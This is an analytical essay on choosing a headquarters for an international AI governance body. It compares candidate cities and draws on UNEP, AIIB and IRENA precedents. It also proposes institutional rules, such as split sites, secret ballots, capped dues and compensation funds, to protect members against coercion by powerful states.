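Host countries seem to get more of the jobs. *A Representative Bureaucracy Perspective on Workforce Composition in International Organizations* (Badache, 2020) used the UN Secretariat's personnel records to examine why some countries have more staff there than others. The three main factors were headquarters location, political representation and diplomacy, and the importance of location varied with the type of job.

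The effect of local hiring depends on the type of job. UN agencies usually hire clerks, drivers and other support staff locally, and recruit the professionals who write reports and run programmes from around the world. A Kenyan majority among the drivers in Nairobi would give Kenya no influence over environmental policy. But professionals can also be hired locally, because people who have worked for one organization in a city are well placed to apply to another there. Dairon and Badache's *Understanding International Organizations' Headquarters as Ecosystems* describes such a labour pool in Geneva, based partly on 50 interviews there.

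The effect of location is hard to isolate in the UN Secretariat's 2016 staff numbers. The Secretariat had 41,081 employees, including 2,636 Americans, 1,470 French and 907 British (UN Tribune's *Where Do The 41,000 People Working for the UN Secretariat Come From?* (2016)). France and Britain have about the same population, and some of the difference between them may be because France is next to Geneva, but French is also one of the Secretariat's two working languages. Americans made up only about 6 percent of the staff, even though the headquarters is in New York and the United States paid 22 percent of the regular budget.

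Hiring policy can limit a powerful state's advantage. *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (Parizek and Stephen 2021) found that staff in the UN system came to resemble the world's population more closely between 1997 and 2015, mainly because powerful states became less overrepresented. The change was greatest in large, prominent organizations. A new AI body would have less room to do this because it would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them live in the United States or China. A seat in Shanghai or San Francisco would make it easier to hire them, but would also increase the share of staff from the host state.

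### Nairobi and the claim that location is not influence

Sir Mark Lyall Grant, a former British ambassador to the UN, argued at the Chatham House event that people should not confuse location with influence. The UN has large offices in Nairobi and Bangkok, he said, but they have not made Kenya or Thailand more influential. He expected agencies leaving expensive cities to choose whichever place offered the best deal. He also said moving a headquarters would not change relations among the major powers. The African Union's own Peace and Security Council has not ended the wars in Sudan or Congo.

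UNEP is a good test of his claim because governments chose Nairobi partly to change who had influence. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly (1972) noted that the headquarters of the UN and its specialized agencies were all in developed states in North America and Western Europe, and called for a fairer geographical distribution. Kenya's bid surprised many delegates, who had been considering cities such as Geneva, London, New Delhi and Mexico City (The Standard's *How Kenya won battle to host Unep in Nairobi*). The Assembly adopted the resolution by 128 votes to none, with no abstentions, according to UNEP.

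Northeastern University's *Location Effects of the UN Environment Program (UNEP) in Nairobi Kenya* concludes that hosting UNEP raised Kenya's standing in global governance, and it attributes the country's ratification of several environmental treaties partly to UNEP's presence. Kenya has taken a leading role on several causes and in building African regional institutions. Lyall Grant's claim is too strong if it means that a host gains nothing.

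He is closer to the truth about poorer countries as a group. Northeastern University found that the Nairobi seat had not brought the greater input from developing countries that its supporters had promised. Many of those countries had no mission there, and poor air links and immigration restrictions made it harder to take part. For a delegate from Bolivia or Cambodia, a headquarters in another developing country can be less accessible than one in Switzerland.

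UNEP's location in Nairobi also made it harder for the organization to coordinate with other environmental bodies and attract qualified staff, according to Dairon and Badache's summary of Ivanova's research. *UNEP in Global Environmental Governance* (Ivanova, 2010) examines the location alongside the organization's design and leadership. After the 1992 Earth Summit, UNEP moved the official in charge of its worldwide environmental monitoring to Geneva. He recalls in an article for the International Environment Forum that communications in Nairobi were too poor for him to work with 50 parts of the UN system. The internet has since removed much of that difficulty, so a new body in Nairobi would not start with the same disadvantage.

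UNEP also had a major success while based in Nairobi. Its director, Mostafa Tolba, led the negotiations for the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty's secretariat is still in the city. Governments wanted an agreement on ozone and had money to support it, and UNEP's distance from the main diplomatic centres did not stop them from reaching one.

### What surveys reveal about legitimacy

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether changing only an organization's seat affects people's acceptance of its authority. The closest work measures confidence in existing organizations. In *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues found that elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States generally had more confidence in international organizations than ordinary citizens did. People's political values and their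 trust in their own national institutions helped explain who had confidence in these organizations.

That study covered the UN, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court. All six are headquartered in the United States or Western Europe, so their scores can't show whether basing a similar body in Nairobi or Shanghai would raise or lower people's trust in it.

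Many people may not know where an organization is based. The World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, includes a quiz question on whether the IMF is in Washington, London or Geneva. Researchers could use the answers to check whether people who know the right city judge the IMF differently. Any difference might not be due to the location, though, because people who know the answer probably also differ from those who don't in education and politics.

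The evidence is better on which governments people trust with AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. These answers are about governments as regulators, so they don't predict support for an international body that one of them hosts. But if people judge a body by its host, a seat in the United States or China would put it at a disadvantage in many countries.

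An experiment could test this by describing the same AI body to four groups of people, each given a different combination of founder (China or Switzerland) and headquarters (Geneva or Shanghai). Comparing the groups would let researchers separate the effect of the founder from that of the city.

For governments, the nearest equivalent is the votes on headquarters. The 128 votes for Nairobi and the UAE's large majority suggest that many governments see a concentration of headquarters in the West as unfair. Samir Puri of Chatham House expects the symbolism of location to attract more scrutiny as economic power spreads. But governments also want the jobs and prestige of hosting, and one that talks about fairness may hope to host the next organization itself. Moving a headquarters also can't settle who is represented or whether the organization serves only the powerful, and Kathryn Nwajiaku-Dahou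 of ODI, a London development institute, told the same event that the UN's legitimacy depends on both.

### The founder who also hosts and pays

It is hard to tell how much the seat matters when the same state founds, funds and hosts an organization. The division of these roles varies across the four cases.

| Organization | Seat | Who led its creation | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
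| AIIB | Beijing | China | Members' capital, 30 percent of it from China at the start |
| IRENA | Abu Dhabi | Germany | Members' dues, plus extra money from the UAE and Germany |
| UNEP | Nairobi | A UN conference in Stockholm | Mostly donors, who often choose what it pays for |
| WAICO | Shanghai | China | No published budget, though China has promised most of the aid |

Money matters more than the seat at UNEP. Donors in Europe and elsewhere have much more say over which projects go ahead than Kenya, which hosts the headquarters in Nairobi. The Embassy of Belarus in Kenya reports that more than 80 percent of UNEP's funding is earmarked or comes from outside its regular budget, and that only about 38 percent of its roughly 3,000 staff work in Nairobi.

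China's veto at the AIIB also comes from the money it put in, so China would keep the same share of the votes if the bank moved to Singapore. China would lose its control over visas and much of its everyday contact with the staff, but these matter less in a bank whose directors live abroad.

China has no formal veto at WAICO, however much it pays, so it would have to rely more on informal influence. If WAICO moved to another country, China would lose its control over entry but would still control the aid.

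## Which seats and which rules would withstand pressure

WAICO's members never had to choose between cities, because China offered Shanghai when it proposed the organization. The states creating the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution have had to start from nothing. The centre will help poorer countries when foreign investors bring claims against them, and the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has been preparing its statute. UNCITRAL's *The location of the headquarters of the Advisory Centre and regional offices* lists six criteria for the headquarters:

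- support from the host, including money, premises and a legal framework
- a stable environment
- access that is easy and affordable, above all for poor countries
- a fairer spread of organizations around the world
- conditions that attract qualified staff
- closeness to other organizations the centre would work with

Governments disagreed about the weight of each criterion, and the secretariat warned that one place could hardly satisfy them all.

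None of the six criteria covers pressure on the host from another country. An earlier draft, UNCITRAL's *Criteria to determine the location of the headquarters and regional offices*, came closer by including access free of political and legal obstacles, and easy visas for staff and their families. The revised list omits both. That may do little harm to a small office of investment lawyers, but the founders of an AI body would need to restore these two criteria.

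In December 2025, eight governments presented bids to host the Advisory Centre, according to UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026): Armenia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, France, Ghana, Morocco and Thailand. By July 2026 most had in effect withdrawn, but Thailand still wanted the headquarters in Bangkok and Morocco in Rabat. UNCITRAL was looking for consensus, so neither could win by outvoting the other. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by Russian legal researchers who observed the session, reports that UNCITRAL therefore sent the statute to the General Assembly without a location. UNCITRAL hopes to recommend a city in 2027.

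The founders of an AI body could also choose its seat last, because a city has more reason to offer attractive terms while it is still bidding. Eco-Business' *Behind the race to host the high seas treaty* describes such a contest, with Chile, China and Belgium all bidding for the new treaty's headquarters. Before voting, members could ask each bidder for a published headquarters agreement with binding arbitration.

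### Six possible seats

| Seat | Entry for delegates | Legal protection | Host's exposure to coercion | Cost to poor states | Technical expertise nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Good for officials, harder for some researchers | Strong, with independent courts | High, through exports | Low for the many with missions there | Good |
| Shanghai | At China's discretion, and very doubtful for Taiwan | Terms unpublished, courts under party control | Low | High, with few missions | Excellent, mostly Chinese |
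| New York | The host has refused visas | Detailed, but the host once refused to arbitrate | Low | Low for the many with missions there | Good |
| Singapore | Usually easy | Reliable courts, few large organizations to learn from | High, through trade and technology | Fairly high | Excellent, American and Chinese |
| Nairobi | Usually easy | Long experience with the UN | High, through aid and loans | Moderate | Limited |
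| Abu Dhabi | Good so far | Little judicial independence | High, through chips and defence | Moderate | Growing quickly |

The United States and China are the hosts least exposed to coercion and also the most able to practise it. A seat in New York or Shanghai would be safe from most foreign tariffs, but it would give a frontier state control over who can enter the host country, in addition to its control over chips or minerals.

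Switzerland is trying to keep Geneva attractive. In a July 2025 speech, a Swiss official announced a package of 269 million francs to stabilize and strengthen the city's role in diplomacy (Digital Watch, *Welcome address*, 2025). The money is for international Geneva as a whole, not just AI. The city will also host the next global AI summit on June 21 and 22, 2027 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The summit is expected to cost nearly six million francs, and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, will be in charge of carrying out its aims. The government has promised that sponsors will have no influence (La Télé, *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève*, 2026).

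The organizations already in Geneva are a better argument for putting a permanent body there than a two-day summit, which proves little about how the city would treat one. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* argues that existing rules on trade, human rights, intellectual property and security already cover much of what AI does, and that governments should apply those rules before writing new ones. Diplo, the training organization behind Digital Watch, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to play a part in the summit. Diplo is right that an AI body in Geneva could easily consult the relevant agencies, but none of them tests frontier models.

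Geneva's neutrality is also less secure than it was. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia has since refused to treat it as neutral. The American tariffs of 2025 showed how exposed the Swiss economy is.

Singapore has the strongest claim to be a meeting place for American and Chinese companies. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there and that China's Tencent has invested more. But the United States and China have each recently ignored the city's neutrality. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. The following April, China ordered the companies to undo the sale. In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's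 Mythos model, which Ang saw as a sign that Singapore could lose access to the best American systems. A testing centre in Singapore would face the same risk, because its location would not change who controls the models.

Singapore also barred 27 activists from the 2006 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank, which it hosted, even though the organizers had accredited them. It admitted most of them only after the World Bank protested.

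Abu Dhabi has a better record of admitting foreign delegations than many people would expect. Israel opened a mission to the International Renewable Energy Agency there in 2015, five years before the United Arab Emirates recognized Israel. China would be unlikely to let Taiwan open a similar mission in Shanghai. But Abu Dhabi is exposed to American pressure because its AI industry relies on American technology. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. War is another risk in the Gulf. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha.

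### The best seat depends on the task

A forum needs to admit every delegation and be cheap for poor states to attend, so Geneva suits it well. A scientific panel can do most of its work online, so it mainly needs a secretariat in a country whose courts would protect the staff and their files.

The location of an inspectorate's headquarters matters less than the location of the sites it inspects. The IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna but keeps regional inspection offices in Toronto and Tokyo. An AI inspectorate would need offices within reach of the largest data centres, which means in or near the United States and China. Both governments would also have to trust the headquarters' host country with their companies' secrets. This suggests a country that is allied with neither and has a secure laboratory, and few candidates meet both conditions.

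A computing site needs electricity, engineers and a supply of chips that nobody can easily cut off. Delegates would rarely visit. In 2019 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH Zurich proposed Switzerland for this too, as the home of a politically neutral centre for basic AI research. Switzerland has since helped launch ICAIN, a network that connects universities and two supercomputing centres to give more researchers access to AI computing.

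The table below shows how much the choice of task can matter. The scores, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), are illustrative, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Criterion | Geneva | Singapore | Shanghai | Weight for a forum | Weight for a computing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry for delegates | 4 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| Legal protection | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Host's resistance to coercion | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0% | 30% |
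| Low cost to poor states | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| Technical expertise | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| Total for a forum | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | | |
| Total for a computing site | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 | | |

Geneva ranks first as the seat of a forum and last as a computing site, while Shanghai ranks last as a forum and first as a computing site. The computing-site result is fairly stable. Geneva overtakes Shanghai only if legal protection makes up more than about 54 percent of the total weight, assuming the other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other.

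But adding up scores lets good engineers make up for weak courts, and a government afraid of the host might not accept that. It could require a minimum score instead. If the seat must score at least 3 on legal protection, Shanghai is excluded and Singapore ranks first for the computing site.

### Rules about place

Since no seat is safe from every kind of pressure, founders would also need protective rules. Each of the eight below has a precedent in another organization or treaty.

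| Rule | Threat it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split sites | One host obstructs the work | More offices and more agreements |
| Rotating meetings | One host keeps refusing the same visitors | Less use of permanent missions |
| Right to relocate | A host turns hostile | A long disruption |
| Secret ballots | Punishment for a vote | Less accountability at home |
| Capped dues and a reserve | A large member withholds money | Higher dues for everyone else |
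| Weighted voting | A strong state leaves or ignores decisions | More power for strong states |
| Independent computing | Suppliers cut off chips or cloud services | Equipment that ages quickly |
| Mutual compensation | Trade penalties against a few members | A large bill for the rest |

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organization, is a good model for splitting an organization across countries. It has its headquarters in Reading, England, its supercomputers in Bologna and another office in Bonn, which it opened because Brexit made it difficult to do EU-funded work from Britain. A dispute with the British government would not stop the computers in Italy, but the Italian government could stop them, so dividing the work only limits how much damage each host can do. To survive the complete loss of a site, an organization has to keep a second copy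 of whatever is there elsewhere.

Where data is stored also determines which government can demand it. The US Treasury used to obtain SWIFT's financial messages from a data centre in Virginia. At the end of 2009, SWIFT began keeping messages sent within Europe on European servers, and the United States had to negotiate an agreement with the EU to keep its access. An AI body could store confidential test results outside both frontier states so that neither could demand them.

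Many regional offices exist to make an organization easier to reach and offer little protection from pressure. In 2026, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank, opened its first staffed office outside Washington, in Singapore. Bar & Bench's *ICSID launches first staffed office outside Washington in Singapore* (2026) describes the office as a regional hub for disputes, training and outreach. UNCITRAL's *Issues relating to the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) reports that one candidate to host the Advisory Centre proposed offices across all five of the UN's regional groups. The centre's expected budget is about $4.5 million, so a headquarters and five offices would have an average of $750,000 each, enough for a handful of staff.

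Rotation is already normal for international AI meetings. The global summits have been in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and the UN's Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York. Rotation prevents any single host from shutting out the same delegation every year. But a new host may shut out someone else, as Singapore did in 2006, and a poor state can't keep a diplomat in every host city. Rotation also gives an organization practice in moving. When unrest forced Chile to give up the UN climate conference in October 2019, Spain opened it in Madrid less than five weeks later.

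Moving a headquarters is much harder than moving a conference. The Advisory Centre's draft statute lets the centre's Governing Committee do so, temporarily or permanently, if "exceptional circumstances" damage the work so badly that the location is "no longer suitable". It is unclear whether a refused visa would be enough, since the office would still be open and most members could enter. An AI body's founders could name the triggers in advance, such as the host barring a member's accredited delegate or refusing to arbitrate, and exclude the host from the vote.

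The African Development Bank showed that a large organization can survive such a move. It left Abidjan for Tunis in 2003 because of the civil conflict in Côte d'Ivoire and returned in 2014. The International Investment Bank, a small Russian-led lender, fared worse. It moved from Moscow to Budapest in 2019, but in April 2023 the United States sanctioned it, Hungary announced a day later that it would leave the bank, and the bank returned to Moscow. The right to leave is useful only if a safer host is willing to accept the organization.

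### Rules about votes and money

The UN General Assembly usually elects members of the Security Council by secret ballot, but international bodies rarely vote secretly on policy. An exception is CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, whose members can vote secretly on a proposal if ten of them support a request to do so. They have done this for contested decisions on sharks and other valuable fish. An AI body could copy the rule for decisions that expose members to retaliation and keep its other votes public, so that citizens could still check most of their governments' votes.

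The Advisory Centre's dues are better designed than the UN's. The December 2025 meeting recommended basing each member's share on the UN scale and capping it at a level that rises with the member's UN contribution, from 1 percent of the budget for the least developed countries to 10 percent for the largest contributors. If the United States joined and then stopped paying, the centre would lose at most 10 percent of its income, compared with 22 percent at the UN. A reserve worth a fifth of the annual budget would cover that gap for two years.

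The cap makes membership more expensive for everyone else. The United States and China together owe about 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. If all UN members joined a body that capped each member's share at 10 percent, those two would pay 20 percent together, and the other members' dues would have to rise by more than a third.

The meeting also recommended that the statute take effect only when at least twenty members have joined, five of them least developed countries, and their maximum shares cover the whole budget. Governments refused to count gifts toward that total because gifts are too unreliable. The UN's AI panel, which depends partly on gifts, has no such protection.

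An organization can also earn its own money. The World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva gets more than 90% of its income from patent and trademark fees, so it hardly needs members' dues. An AI body could charge developers for testing their models, but it would then depend on the companies it examines.

Unlike the other rules, weighted voting makes coercion less necessary, because a state that can defeat a measure in a vote has less reason to threaten the members who support it. The fund that helps poorer countries carry out the Montreal Protocol uses a compromise. If its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Donors can therefore block a decision only by acting together.

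This would be hard to copy for frontier AI. In a separate group of just the United States and China, each could block everything. Adding the states that supply chips and machines, such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would remove the individual vetoes, but it is doubtful that either frontier state would join on those terms.

### Independent computing

The weather centre owns its supercomputers, so a cloud provider can't cut it off. An AI body could do the same on a smaller scale and borrow time on public machines in several countries, perhaps through a network like ICAIN. It would then need the consent of several governments to grow, but no single government could suddenly stop all its work.

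The advantage of owning chips doesn't last long, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A body that couldn't replace its equipment for five years could still run published models, but its tests of the largest ones would become slow and expensive. It would also need spare parts and software updates, which often come from the company that sold the chips.

### Sharing the cost of punishment

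The last rule is for members to share the losses of any state that a stronger one punishes. In the earlier example, each government gains 10 by joining, and the coercing state can punish ten members, each of which loses 40. The total loss is 400. If *n* members share it equally, including the ten that were punished, each pays 400/*n* and is left with

10 − 400/*n*.

Each member's share is 10 with 40 members, 8 with 50 and 4 with 100, so membership is worthwhile for everyone once more than 40 members pay.

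That is the same formula as for random punishment. With a compensation fund, the governments at the top of a published list would lose no more than the other members. But the fund doesn't reduce the total damage, and a body with fewer than 40 members would still not be worth joining. If the ten punished states paid nothing into the fund, the body would need more than 50 members.

The coercing state could respond by raising the penalty. If each target lost 80, the bill would be 800 and more than 80 members would have to share it. The rich members might also refuse to pay, so a promise would be less convincing than money already in an account. And the members would have to agree on what counts as punishment, which is difficult when a government blames a customs problem or a trade investigation.

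Compensation could be very expensive. While the 39 percent tariff was in force, Swiss output fell by more than $1 billion in one quarter, over 200 times the Advisory Centre's expected annual budget. The tariff caused only part of that fall, but national treasuries would have to pay for compensation on this scale.

Lithuania received some help of this kind. China blocked much of its trade in late 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. Taiwan responded with a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme for Lithuania. The help came from Taiwan because it had gained from Lithuania's decision, not from a group that had agreed in advance to share the risk.

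The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation, is the closest thing to a standing promise among states to respond together to coercion. It lets the Union answer pressure on one member with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member governments then decide by qualified majority, so one government that fears retaliation can't veto a response. The Union can also ask the coercing state to repair the damage, but the regulation creates no fund to pay the victim if that state refuses.

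In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland. Several European politicians called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, but he dropped the threat within days, before the EU had done so. Financial markets had fallen and he had announced a framework for a deal, so it is unclear whether the instrument influenced his decision. An AI body couldn't easily copy the instrument, which relies on the EU's control of its members' trade policy and on a market that the United States would not want to lose. States without a common market would find it easier to compensate each other than to retaliate together.

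### Threats that no rule removes

Most of these rules protect states only after they join. A stronger state can threaten a government before it signs, when no fund exists yet. Founders could reduce this problem by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when at least 50 states have ratified it, but the first states to sign would still be exposed to threats.

No voting rule or seat can make a frontier state open its data centres or keep its companies' closed models available to outside testers. The problem would be worst if both frontier states opposed the body. Its members could no longer turn to one for the chips, models or markets that the other had withheld, and compensation could cost more than they were willing to pay.

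Sanctions on individuals are almost as hard to counter. An organization can pay a sanctioned official through a local bank but can't restore the official's credit card or visa. A secret ballot hides how a government voted, but it doesn't protect people whose names appear on a scientific report.
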